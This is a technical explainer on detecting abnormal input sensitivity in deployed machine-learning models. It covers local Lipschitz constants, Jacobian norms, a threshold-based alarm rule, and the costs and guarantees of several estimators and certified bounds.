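# Monitoring deployed models for abnormal sensitivity with local Lipschitz estimates

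## What local sensitivity is and how the alarm rule works

A trained machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns input numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, into output numbers. Its sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Developers who measure sensitivity mostly do so before release, on test inputs that may not cover the conditions in which the model later runs. A monitor can measure sensitivity again after release, at the inputs the running system receives, and raise an alarm when it is much higher than it was in testing. This check uses a measure of sensitivity called the Lipschitz constant.

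### The Lipschitz constant and the Jacobian

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖

holds for every pair of inputs a and b. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, describe L as the maximum ratio between variations in the output and variations in the input. If L is 3, an input error of 0.1 never moves the output by more than 0.3. The value depends on how one measures length. Ordinary Euclidean length is the convention here, but some of the work below uses the largest single coordinate instead, and constants from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

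The local Lipschitz constant, L(x, r), is defined the same way, except that a and b must both lie within distance r of a chosen point x. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) defines it for an arbitrary region of inputs and then works with balls of radius r around a point. In a monitor, x is the operating point, which is the input the model is currently handling, and r is the size of the input errors that the operator worries about.

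Derivatives give a second route to the same number. The Jacobian J(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at a point z, and it predicts the effect of a small step δ: f(z + δ) ≈ f(z) + J(z)δ. Steps of equal length in different directions usually produce output changes of different lengths. The spectral norm ‖J(z)‖ is the gain in the worst direction, that is, the longest output change that a step of length 1 produces under J(z). Take a Jacobian with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A unit step along the second coordinate grows to length 4 and no other direction does better, so the spectral norm is 4. (The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is 5 here. It is never smaller than the spectral norm.)

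On a ball, L(x, r) equals the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian reaches anywhere inside. To see that it cannot be larger, take two inputs a and b in the ball. The straight line between them stays inside the ball, and the total change in output is the sum of the small changes along that line:

f(b) − f(a) = ∫₀¹ J(a + t(b − a)) (b − a) dt.

Each small change is at most the Jacobian norm at that point times the length of the step, so the total change is at most the largest norm on the line times ‖b − a‖. L(x, r) also cannot be smaller than the largest Jacobian norm within distance r of x. At the point where the norm is largest, a small enough step in the direction the Jacobian stretches most makes the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily close to that norm.

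This argument assumes a smooth function, and many neural networks are not smooth. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block, passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, so it has a kink at zero. A network of these units is made of linear pieces and has no Jacobian on the creases where they meet. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) extends the equality to such functions by using a generalized Jacobian, which at a crease contains every weighted average of the Jacobians on the adjoining pieces. An average never has a larger norm than the largest of the Jacobians being averaged, so a computation of the Lipschitz constant can leave the creases out, as *LipBaB* (2021) also concludes. Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for open sets in general, but the straight-line step needs a convex set. Balls are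 convex, so a monitor that uses them meets this requirement.

Software such as PyTorch can still return the wrong slope exactly on a crease. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − σ(x) + σ(−x), where σ is the ReLU. PyTorch takes the slope of σ at zero to be zero, so it returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost all ReLU networks avoid this error.

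L(x, r) is the maximum Jacobian norm over the ball, so the norm at x can be smaller, and sometimes much smaller if the function turns steep a short distance away. The gap closes as the ball shrinks. Xu and Sivaranjani found that, on very small balls, their upper bounds for L(x, r) came close to the Jacobian norm at x.

### The alarm rule

The rule has four steps.

1. Before release, estimate local sensitivity at many test inputs and summarise the results in one reference value, L_ref.
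2. Choose a safety multiplier κ, a number above 1, which sets how far live sensitivity may exceed the reference.
3. In operation, estimate the local sensitivity at the input that the model is handling.
4. Raise an alarm when the estimate exceeds κ · L_ref. Equivalently, divide the estimate by L_ref to get the sensitivity ratio, and raise an alarm when the ratio exceeds κ.

The alarm rule depends heavily on how one summarises the test results, sets κ and estimates sensitivity at a live input, but a one-dimensional example shows its logic. Suppose the model computes f(x) = x for x ≤ 1 and f(x) = 1 + 8(x − 1) for x > 1. Its developers tested it only on inputs between 0 and 1, where the slope is 1, so L_ref = 1. They set κ = 2.

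An input of 1.3 then arrives. The slope and the sensitivity ratio there are both 8, so the alarm fires. The model returns f(1.3) = 3.4, but if the sensor reads 0.05 too high, the true value is 1.25 and the output should have been 3.0. The error changes the output by 0.4, whereas the same error at an input of 0.5 would have changed it by 0.05. No test between 0 and 1 could have revealed this higher sensitivity.

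The radius matters at an input of 0.95, where the slope is 1. A monitor that checks only the Jacobian at that point raises no alarm. With r = 0.1, the ball extends past the kink to 1.05, and L(0.95, 0.1) is 8. This larger value is the relevant one if sensor errors can be as large as 0.1, since an upward error of that size moves the output from 0.95 to 1.4.

The sensitivity check responds to how the model behaves at an input, whether or not the input looks unusual. A range check that fires on any input outside 0 to 1 would also have caught 1.3. But it would fire at −0.5 too, where the model behaves exactly as it did in testing, and it would miss an untested steep patch between two test inputs.

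### Why one constant for the whole model does not serve

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole model, computed before release, would be simpler to use but can't show where the model is more sensitive. In the example this global constant is 8, which guarantees that no input error grows more than eightfold. Because it has to cover the steepest part of the model, it is the same at an input of 0.5 as at 1.3. An operator who knows only the global constant must allow for an output error of 0.4 at 0.5, eight times the largest error that can actually occur there. The global constant also stays the same unless the model is retrained, so no input can push it over a threshold.

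Local constants are no easier to compute exactly. Jordan and Dimakis show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation. For two common ways of measuring length, the unavoidable error factor grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem. Their exact method takes exponential time in the worst case, and they doubt it would scale to the largest image classifiers. For a network of realistic size, the number in step 3 will therefore be an estimate or a bound, and a monitor's designer needs to know whether it is above or below the true value.

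### Earlier uses of a Lipschitz constant at run time

Monitors have used Lipschitz constants on running systems since at least 2021. *ModelGuard* (Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks whether a physical system's behavior is consistent with a model. The model takes some known inputs and some unknown quantities with known limits, such as the position and heading of a small robotic car. The tool tries random values for the unknown quantities, searching for a set at which the model reproduces a record of observed outputs to within a tolerance ε. A single match proves that the record is consistent with the model.

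A miss is where the Lipschitz constant comes in. If the model's output at one setting misses the record by more than ε, the settings close by must miss too, because the output cannot change fast enough to close the gap. The tool can cross out every setting within a distance of

(size of the miss − ε) / L.

With L = 64 and a miss that exceeds the tolerance by 0.64, that distance is 0.01. The tool then computes a statistical lower bound on the share of all settings it has ruled out, and uses that bound as its confidence that the record is inconsistent.

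Carpenter and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, a simulated underwater vehicle and a real model racecar, with Lipschitz constants of 3.47, 64 and 64 respectively. For the racecar they used 88 records of laser distance measurements. The tool found 55 of them consistent with the model and reached an average confidence of about 0.6 on the others. They also plotted four drives, two of which ended in a crash, and outlined an alarm that fires when more than two thirds of a one-second window looks inconsistent. This alarm would have fired three seconds before the car crashed. The result is encouraging, but it rests on four drives and a threshold they call hypothetical. Reaching high confidence in an inconsistency also took too long for live use.

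Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, used the Lipschitz constant to avoid repeating slow proofs. While a network runs, their system repeatedly proves that every input in the current range leads to an output in an allowed range. If the input range has shifted only slightly since the last proof, the constant limits how far the outputs can have shifted, and often no new proof is necessary. In their illustration, L is 2, the earlier outputs lay between 2 and 10, and the inputs have moved by 1. The new outputs must then lie between 0 and 12, which is inside the allowed range of −2 to 12. In a human motion prediction task, adding this shortcut to another one cut the average computation time from 2.4 to 1.4 seconds.

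Both methods use a value of L obtained in advance. Wei and Liu write that it "can be computed offline in advance" because the network does not change. A ModelGuard alarm therefore means that the model cannot reproduce the observations, perhaps because a fin has broken. It does not indicate how steep the model is at that moment. Using one constant everywhere also limits both methods. The neighbourhood that ModelGuard rules out shrinks as L grows, and Wei and Liu report that their shortcut helps less in deeper and wider networks because those have larger constants. The alarm rule instead measures L at each operating point and uses the result as the warning signal.

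No published system or trial appears to use that exact rule, with a live local estimate, an offline reference value and a multiplier relating the two. Searches of preprints, patents and the wider web found none, though a company could well run such a check without writing about it. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), lists 16 monitors in a table, and none uses the rule. The closest one tracks the robustness radius, roughly how far an input can move before the model's answer changes.

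The live alarm most similar to this one is probably Clemont, a tool from *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) that watches a model's stream of decisions. It fires when two inputs less than a fixed distance ε apart have produced outputs more than a fixed distance δ apart. Any such pair proves that the Lipschitz constant of a region containing both inputs exceeds δ/ε, so Clemont detects a kind of steepness. But it can fire only after two similar inputs have arrived, and the user sets its thresholds as constants, with no reference value from testing. Among monitors that use the Jacobian, the most similar is a score from *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026). The score multiplies the squared speed of drift in the inputs by the model's squared steepness in the direction of the drift.

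### Fragile is not the same as wrong

An alarm means that a small error in the input could change the output by far more than expected from testing. The output may still be correct. If the quantity that the example model predicts really does rise eight times as fast beyond 1, then 3.4 is the right answer at 1.3. The alarm is still useful, because a sensor error of 0.05 would change that answer by 0.4.

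Some steepness is unavoidable because a classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and nearly identical inputs on either side of a class boundary rightly get different labels. Gupta and colleagues give this as one reason why demanding robustness against every possible input is unrealistic for classification. A monitor of local sensitivity will also tend to fire near these boundaries, whether the classifier's answer is correct or not.

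A model can also be wrong where it is not steep. A model that returns zero for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so it never sets off the alarm, even when its answers are badly wrong. Similarly, if the true relation between 0 and 1 were 2x, the example model would be off by 0.5 at an input of 0.5, but the sensitivity ratio there would still be 1, which looks normal. Schotschneider and colleagues treat mistakes on inputs of the same kind as the training data as a safety concern in their own right, and such mistakes need not occur where the model is steep. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the case again, for instance by taking a second sensor reading or, as Gupta and colleagues suggest for their own tool, by sending the case to a human expert.

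## Choosing what to measure and estimating it at a live input

Before estimating L(x, r), a monitor's designer must choose which output to watch, how to scale the inputs, how to measure distance and how large to make r. These choices can matter more than the choice of estimator, because a badly chosen output or unit can hide the steepness the monitor should detect.

### Which output to watch

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A monitor can track the logits, the probabilities or the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits, but the probabilities are usually the worst choice.

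*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which earlier work had put at 1. A change in the logits therefore moves the probabilities by at most half as much, and by far less when the model is confident. With two classes and a margin m, the probability of the leading class is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope with respect to m is p(1 − p), which falls toward 0 as m grows.

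Suppose that an input has a margin of 10, and that the margin changes by up to 100 per unit of input. If that slope holds, an input error of 0.1 in the worst direction reduces the margin to 0, where the classifier is about to change its answer. But the probability p is 0.99995, and its slope is only about 0.0045. At an input with a margin of 0, the same logit slope gives a probability slope of 25. An alarm on probabilities would therefore respond mainly to how close an input is to a class boundary, and would not fire on confident answers however steep the logits were.

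Logits don't saturate in this way, but they can change without affecting the output. If a change in the input raises every logit by 50, the Jacobian of the logits is large even though the ranking and the probabilities stay the same. The margin leaves out this shared change. It also takes little compute to monitor. Because the margin is a single number, its Jacobian has one row, the gradient g, and the spectral norm is the length of g, which one backward pass through the network computes. However, the second-place class can change, since the logit of the third-place class may gain on the top logit faster. With few classes, it therefore makes sense to compute the gap between the top class and every other class.

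The monitor should also record the margin m, since a slope of 100 is much less worrying at a margin of 1,000 than at a margin of 1. Xu and Sivaranjani combine the two in a standard guarantee. If L bounds the sensitivity of the logits within distance ε of x, no input change shorter than m/(√2 · L) can alter the predicted class, provided that this length is no greater than ε. The √2 appears because a change of Euclidean length d in the logits can change the difference between two of them by up to √2 · d. On a small digit classifier trained for smoothness, the guaranteed distance was on average 6.14 times as long with their local bounds as with a single constant for the whole model.

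If a model predicts several physical quantities in different units, such as a temperature in degrees and a flow in litres per second, the monitor should treat each output separately or divide each by the change that would matter to the operator before combining them in one vector length. Rescaling the output by a constant leaves the ratio of live sensitivity to L_ref unchanged only if the same scaling applies to both. If engineers halve all the logits after release to make the probabilities less extreme, live sensitivity halves too, and they have to update L_ref.

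### Units, length and radius

Sensitivity is output change per unit of input, so it depends on the choice of unit, which causes trouble especially when the inputs have different units. Suppose a model reads a temperature and a pressure, and its output changes by 2 per degree and by 0.01 per pascal. The sensitivity to temperature is 200 times larger in these units, but pressure is the greater concern if the thermometer is typically off by 0.5 degrees and the pressure gauge by 200 pascals, because those errors change the output by 1 and 2. Dividing each input by its typical error before measuring lengths makes the sensitivities comparable. This multiplies each column of the Jacobian by the typical error of that input.

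The right measure of length depends on how the input errors combine. If a model reads 100 sensors and its output has a slope of 1 with respect to each, the Euclidean length of the gradient is √100 = 10. Independent sensor errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 then produce an output error with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so Euclidean length suits independent errors. But a shared fault that shifts every sensor by 0.1 in the same direction moves the output by 10. If the operator knows only that no sensor is off by more than 0.1, the largest single error is a more natural measure of the input change. The worst-case slope is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is 100.

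This is best settled before picking software, because converting a bound from one measure to another can make it much larger. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) measures inputs and outputs by their largest coordinate. To compare its results with those of a method that uses Euclidean length, it multiplies that method's bounds by √d, where d is the number of inputs. This factor is 4 for 16 inputs and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 inputs.

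The radius r should reflect the errors that the system actually meets. If each of the 150,528 input values, on a scale from 0 to 1, carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noisy image lies about 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9 from the clean one. A ball of radius 3.9 would contain this noise, but it also contains images that move the full 3.9 in the steepest direction. Random noise typically moves the image by only about 0.01 along any one direction fixed in advance. For independent noise, a radius of a few hundredths is therefore a more realistic limit on movement in the steepest direction. A larger radius makes sense for faults that shift many inputs together, such as a dirty lens or a badly calibrated gauge. Comparing readings from before and after cleaning or recalibration gives the size of that shift.

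### What an estimate can prove

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is an NP-hard problem with no known fast method, and it becomes slow even for small networks. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the exact method of Jordan and Dimakis took 16 seconds on a network with 32 units in each hidden layer. With 64 units per layer, it had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

A live monitor therefore works with either a lower estimate or an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. A lower estimate above the threshold κ · L_ref proves that the model is that steep somewhere in the ball, but one below the threshold is inconclusive because the estimator may have missed a steeper direction. An upper bound below the threshold proves that the model's sensitivity stays under it throughout the ball. If the upper bound is above the threshold, the result is inconclusive because the bound may be loose.

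### Random probes

The simplest estimator needs only the model's outputs.

1. Draw k random directions u, each of length 1.
2. Run the model on x and on each probe x + hu, where the probe length h is at most r.
3. Divide the length of each output change by h.
4. Report the largest quotient or the root-mean-square, which is the square root of the average squared quotient.

This takes k extra runs of the model, which suitable hardware can process as one batch. Each quotient compares two points inside the ball, so it can't exceed L(x, r) apart from rounding error, but even the largest quotient can be far below L(x, r).

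To see how far, take a single output with gradient g. For a short probe the quotient is close to |g · u|. Turn the coordinate axes so that the first one points along g. Then g · u = ‖g‖u₁, where u₁ is the first coordinate of u. The squares of all d coordinates of u add up to 1, and since no direction is special, each has the same average, 1/d. The average of (g · u)² is therefore ‖g‖²/d, and the root-mean-square response is

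‖g‖ / √d.

For the image with 150,528 inputs, this is about 0.26% of the true slope. Taking the largest of many probes helps little. In high dimensions u₁ is close to normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√d, and the largest of 100 such draws, ignoring sign, is typically about 2.7 standard deviations. The largest of 100 probes therefore reaches about 0.7% of the true slope, and the largest of 10,000 reaches only about 1%. With only ten inputs, the largest of 100 probes typically reaches three quarters of the true slope, so random probes can work well for a model that reads a few sensors.

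If the operator worries only about independent sensor noise, a small response to the probes can accurately reflect the risk, because the probes resemble that noise and measure its effect on the output. But they miss a change that someone has aimed along the gradient.

Using the same estimator before release and in operation cancels part of the bias. The factor 1/√d depends only on the number of inputs, so it cancels in the sensitivity ratio. If the slope of a single output rises from 2 to 10, the root-mean-square response rises from 2/388 to 10/388, and the ratio is still 5. With 100 probes, chance moves the root-mean-square by about 7%, which matters little if κ is 2. The estimator's settings also have to match before and after release. The largest of 1,000 probes is typically about a quarter higher than the largest of 100, so a monitor that used 100 probes offline and 1,000 live would show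 a ratio of about 1.25 with no change in the model.

The rest of the bias appears when the model has many outputs. Here it helps to describe the Jacobian by its singular values, which are its gains along a set of perpendicular input directions. The spectral norm is the largest of them, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Random probes track the Frobenius norm. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses this to estimate that norm without building the Jacobian J. It multiplies J by random vectors v whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of ‖Jv‖² equals the squared Frobenius norm.

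Suppose a model has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and all 1,000 singular values equal 1 in testing. At a live input, one of them rises to 5 while the others stay at 1. The spectral norm grows fivefold, but the Frobenius norm grows only 1.2%, from √1,000 ≈ 31.6 to √(999 + 25) = 32. With κ = 2, an alarm based on the spectral norm fires. An alarm based on the root-mean-square of random probes does not, because its ratio is about 1.01. The singular value would have to rise to about 55 before the Frobenius norm doubled. Matching the estimators does not help here, because the two norms respond differently to the same change in the singular values.

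Very short probes also lose accuracy to rounding. With ‖g‖ = 1, a probe of length 0.001 on the large image typically changes the output by about 0.0000026. If the output is near 10, neighbouring numbers in standard 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.000001 apart, so the change spans only two or three steps. In the 16-bit formats that many production systems use, the change is rounded to zero. Where the software can differentiate the model, a forward derivative product avoids subtracting two nearly equal outputs. It computes Jv, the rate of change of the output as the input moves along v, in one pass through the network.

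### Power iteration on the Jacobian

Power iteration finds the steepest direction of J(x) systematically. It starts with a random vector v of length 1 and repeats two steps.

1. Compute u = J(x)v with a forward derivative product.
2. Compute J(x)ᵀu with a backward derivative product, rescale the result to length 1, and use it as the new v.

After a few rounds, ‖J(x)v‖ estimates the spectral norm. This works because each round multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value, then rescales v, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates.

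The estimate converges quickly in the example with 999 singular values of 1 and one of 5. A typical random start has one thousandth of its squared length in the steep direction, which gives an estimate of 1.01. One round multiplies the ratio of that share to the rest by 625, which raises the estimate to 3.2, and a second round raises it to 4.99. If the two largest singular values are close together, the direction takes longer to settle, but the estimate is barely affected because both gains are nearly the same.

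*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) works out the two products for a ReLU network. At a given input, away from the creases, every unit is either on or off, and the Jacobian is

J(x) = W_L Z_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ Z₁ W₁.

The W's are the weight matrices of the L layers, and each Z is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Multiplying v by these matrices one at a time, from right to left, takes about as much computation as running the network. Multiplying by the transposed matrices in the opposite order gives the backward product. Neither product requires storing J(x).

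Avoiding the explicit Jacobian saves a lot of memory, since J(x) has about 150 million entries per image for a classifier with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes. *Model-Aware Regularization For Learning Approaches To Inverse Problems* (2020) reports that the Jacobians for a batch of only ten samples took up 16 gigabytes in a convolutional network, a type common in image processing. On a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, three rounds with derivative products gave almost the same result as three rounds on an explicit Jacobian. This confirms that derivative products can replace the explicit Jacobian, but it doesn't show that three rounds are always enough. A designer can check that by comparing, say, three rounds with thirty on the test inputs.

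*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) points out that the method needs both forward and backward products, and that software offering only backward products can use them to build the forward ones. PyTorch and JAX now provide both. As a rule of thumb, each product takes two to three times as much compute as one run of the model, so three rounds of both products take about as much as 15 runs. A single output such as the margin needs no iteration, because one backward pass gives the whole gradient.

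Many papers also apply power iteration to each layer's weight matrix separately and multiply the results. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) warns that this product may be a loose upper bound. The product is also a constant for the whole model, so it cannot trigger an alarm because it is the same for every input.

The estimate from J(x) never exceeds L(x, r), and running more rounds does not make it reflect a steep patch nearby, such as the one just beyond 0.95 in the one-dimensional model.

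### Searching the ball for a steep pair

Finding such a patch requires searching the ball. Luo and colleagues search directly for the largest gradient norm, using an optimiser that differentiates the norm with respect to the input and moves the input in the direction that increases it. They used this method to check the Lipschitz constants of activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions inside a network. The method assumes that second derivatives exist, and it fails on ReLU networks. Their Jacobian is constant within each linear piece, so the gradient of its norm is zero there and gives the optimiser no direction to follow.

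Searching for a pair of points, a and b, works better.

1. Start with a = x and b a short random step away.
2. Keep a fixed and move b uphill on ‖f(b) − f(a)‖, pulling b back whenever it leaves the ball.
3. Move both points uphill on the quotient ‖f(b) − f(a)‖ / ‖b − a‖, keeping them inside the ball and a minimum distance apart.
4. Repeat from several starts and report the largest quotient found.

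In the same one-dimensional model, with x = 0.95 and r = 0.1, the result depends on where b starts. If b starts at 0.97, step 2 moves it up to the edge of the ball at 1.05, where f(b) = 1.4 and the quotient is (1.4 − 0.95)/0.1 = 4.5. Step 3 then moves a up to the kink at 1, and the quotient becomes 0.4/0.05 = 8, the exact local constant. But if b starts at 0.93, step 2 moves it down to 0.85, the quotient stays at 1, and the search stalls. Several starts are therefore essential. The steepest direction from power iteration, taken both forwards and backwards, is a sensible place to begin.

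Every quotient is computed from two actual inputs, so the result is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. It is usually tighter than the bound from random probes or the Jacobian at x. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* also covers extreme-value fitting, which extrapolates from sampled slopes to a likely maximum but has no formal guarantee.

The search takes considerable computation. Xu and Sivaranjani used 40 uphill steps, each a tenth of the radius long, in a related search for small changes that alter a classifier's answer. With 40 steps from each of five starts, moving both points takes 400 pairs of forward and backward passes, or roughly as much computation as 1,200 ordinary model runs. That is too much for every input to a busy system, but reasonable for a small sample or for inputs that a faster check has flagged.

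### Certified bounds by bound propagation

An upper bound has to hold at every point in the ball, including points a search has not tested. Bound propagation computes such a bound by tracking ranges through the network. Shi and colleagues first compute limits on the input to every ReLU unit over the whole ball. A unit whose input is always positive has a slope of 1, one whose input is always negative has a slope of 0, and an uncertain unit can have any slope from 0 to 1. Their algorithm then works backwards from the output, multiplying by weights and possible slopes layer by layer, to bound the Jacobian's entries and norm.

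The one-dimensional model is f(x) = x + 7σ(x − 1), where σ is the ReLU. Within r = 0.1 of 0.5, the unit is certainly off and the slope is exactly 1. Within the same radius of 0.95, the unit's input ranges from −0.15 to 0.05, so the unit may be on or off. The slope of f therefore lies between 1 and 1 + 7 = 8, and the upper bound of 8 is exact.

Bounds become loose when several units are uncertain at once. The function σ(x) − σ(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. In a ball around 0, however, both units are uncertain, and a method that treats their slopes as independent has to allow for both being on, which gives a bound of 2. In a deep network, this slack multiplies from layer to layer. Shi and colleagues reduce it by bounding the Jacobian's entries with linear functions, whereas the older RecurJac method uses constants. Given extra time, their algorithm also splits an uncertain unit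 into an on case and an off case, bounds each, and keeps the larger result.

On the smallest network in their tests, with 16 inputs and 32 units per hidden layer, they obtained a bound of 12.28 in 7 seconds without splitting. The exact value is 12.13. For larger networks they report averages over 100 test images from the standard datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and TinyImageNet (somewhat larger photographs).

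| Network | Bound of Shi and colleagues | Product of layer norms | Seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 3 fully connected layers | 688 | 3,257 | 5 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 5,473 | 80,240 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers | 18,638 | 1,707,253 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 1,049,448 | 365,293,440 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 4 layers | 4,557 | 1,512,185 | 95 |
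| TinyImageNet, convolutional, 6 layers | 25,096 | 87,148,664 | 137 |

These figures are without splitting. About a minute of splitting lowered the bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397, but lowered the bound for the convolutional MNIST network only from 5,473 to 5,459.

The bounds are far tighter than the product of layer norms, but no exact values are available for these networks, so nobody knows how loose the bounds still are. This makes a sensitivity ratio hard to interpret. If the bound at a live input is three times the bound in testing, the model may be three times as steep, or the ball may contain more uncertain units. Before using these bounds for an alarm, a designer should check on test inputs whether they rise and fall with the results of a search.

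### Certified bounds by semidefinite programs

A second family of upper bounds starts from a limit on how fast each unit can change. Suppose that all the slopes of unit j in the region lie between α and β. If two inputs differ so that the unit's input changes by Δv and its output by Δφ, then

(Δφ − αΔv)(Δφ − βΔv) ≤ 0,

because Δφ lies between αΔv and βΔv. Now multiply this product by a number λ ≥ 0 for each unit and add up the results. The total is never positive. Suppose one can choose the λ's so that

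L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² + (the total) ≥ 0

for every possible combination of changes, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. Then L²‖Δx‖² ≥ ‖Δy‖², and L is a valid upper bound. The left side is a quadratic expression, so the requirement is that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the smallest L under such a requirement is called a semidefinite program.

For a deep network, that matrix becomes very large. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) splits the requirement exactly into a chain of smaller ones, each about the size of one layer, but it gives only a constant for the whole model. ECLipsE-Gen-Local (Xu and Sivaranjani, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) computes a local bound. At each layer, it uses the bound found so far to limit how far each unit's input can move while the model's input stays within the ball. A narrower range often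 gives narrower limits α and β, which tighten the bound for the next layer.

The method has three variants. Acc uses a separate λ for every unit and is usually the tightest, Fast uses one λ per layer, and CF replaces the semidefinite programs with a formula. Xu and Sivaranjani timed them on a laptop, using random networks with 30 to 70 layers, 60 to 120 units per layer, and only five inputs and two outputs. CF took 0.4 to 3.4 seconds, Fast 34 to 369 seconds and Acc 100 to 1,431 seconds. The method covers fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional ones to future work.

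The tightness of the bounds depends heavily on the radius. In a five-layer network with 128 units per layer, the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball was 0.235. Acc gave a bound of 9.2 with r = 1 and 0.95 with r = 1/25, and with r = 1/625 the bound matched the Jacobian norm to three digits. The change was more abrupt in a 30-layer network with a Jacobian norm of 0.0015, where the bound fell from about 85,000 with r = 1/5 to 0.009 with r = 1/25. Some of that drop may reflect real steepness in the larger ball, but most of it is probably slack in the bound. A modest increase in r can therefore make a precise bound useless for monitoring.

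Xu and Sivaranjani recommend starting with CF for online tasks because it is fast. This advice looks doubtful for a sensitivity alarm, because CF's bounds are so loose that they will rarely show that an input's sensitivity is below the alarm threshold. At the smallest radius they tried, 1/3,125, CF gave a bound of 10.3 for the five-layer network, 44 times the Jacobian norm, and about 600,000 for the 30-layer one. CF's formula requires a lower slope limit of zero even for a unit that is certainly on, so it ignores some of the local information.

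Fast and Acc give better results where their run times are acceptable. Xu and Sivaranjani also used Fast to compare two digit classifiers, one of which they trained for smoothness. At every radius, the smoother model had lower average bounds over 20 sample points, and deliberate attacks on the test set changed its answers less often. The bounds also varied more from point to point at small radii, and an alarm can distinguish inputs only if their bounds differ. But the experiment compared two models, so it does not test whether a high bound at one input predicts trouble at that input.

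### Matching the estimator to the system

The table gives computation in model runs where it scales with the model, and in measured seconds for the certified bounds. Developers should compute L_ref with the same estimator and settings they use live. Certified bounds are an exception. A certified bound below the threshold clears an input however the developers obtained L_ref, provided that the bound and L_ref measure the same output with the same units and norm.

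| Estimator | Extra time per input | Access needed | Result for L(x, r) | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random probes | 10–100 model runs, in one batch | Outputs only | Lower estimate, very low with many inputs | Models with few inputs; random sensor noise; systems without access to gradients |
| Gradient of the margin | About 3 model runs | Gradients | Lower estimate; exact slope of the margin at x | Classifiers that must check every input |
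| Power iteration, 3 rounds | About 15 model runs | Forward and backward derivative products | Lower estimate; close to the spectral norm at x | Models with many outputs |
| Search for a steep pair | About 1,200 model runs | Gradients | Lower estimate, usually the highest | Flagged or sampled inputs; steep patches near x |
| Bound propagation (Shi and colleagues) | 5–137 seconds | All weights | Upper bound | Clearing an input when errors have a fixed limit per coordinate |
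| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, CF (Xu and Sivaranjani) | 0.4–3.4 seconds | All weights | Upper bound, often very loose | A quick first attempt at clearing an input |
| ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Fast or Acc (Xu and Sivaranjani) | 34–1,431 seconds | All weights | Upper bound, tight if r is small | Fully connected networks with minutes to spare; offline checks |

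## Setting the offline reference and the safety multiplier

Running an estimator on thousands of test inputs gives thousands of sensitivity values. The alarm rule summarizes them as a single number, L_ref, and multiplies it by κ to get the alarm threshold. A low reference with a large multiplier can therefore give the same threshold as a high reference with a small one. The choice of L_ref still matters, because some summaries of the test results are much less stable than others, and some hide changes that the monitor should detect.

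Suppose developers measure sensitivity at 9,999 held-out inputs (inputs not used in training). The largest value is 1.8. Sensitivity exceeds 0.57 at one input in a hundred and 1.01 at one in a thousand. The examples below use these figures.

### Candidates for the reference value

The most obvious candidate is the maximum, 1.8. It keeps false alarms low, since no test input exceeds it. But it depends on a single input, which may be a corrupted image or a case on a class boundary. The maximum also grows with the size of the test set. In the example, the share of inputs above a given sensitivity falls roughly as the fourth power of that sensitivity. Testing ten times as many inputs would then typically raise the maximum, and the alarm threshold with it, by a factor of 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.78.

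A high quantile is a steadier reference than the maximum. The 99.9% quantile, 1.01, depends on about ten of the largest values and stays roughly the same as the test set grows. With the same fourth-power tail, a fresh set of 9,999 inputs would typically shift the maximum by about 30% and the quantile by about 8%. Ordinary inputs exceed the quantile ten times as often as they exceed the maximum, so the quantile needs a larger multiplier. A limit of 3.6 requires κ = 2 with the maximum and κ ≈ 3.6 with the quantile.

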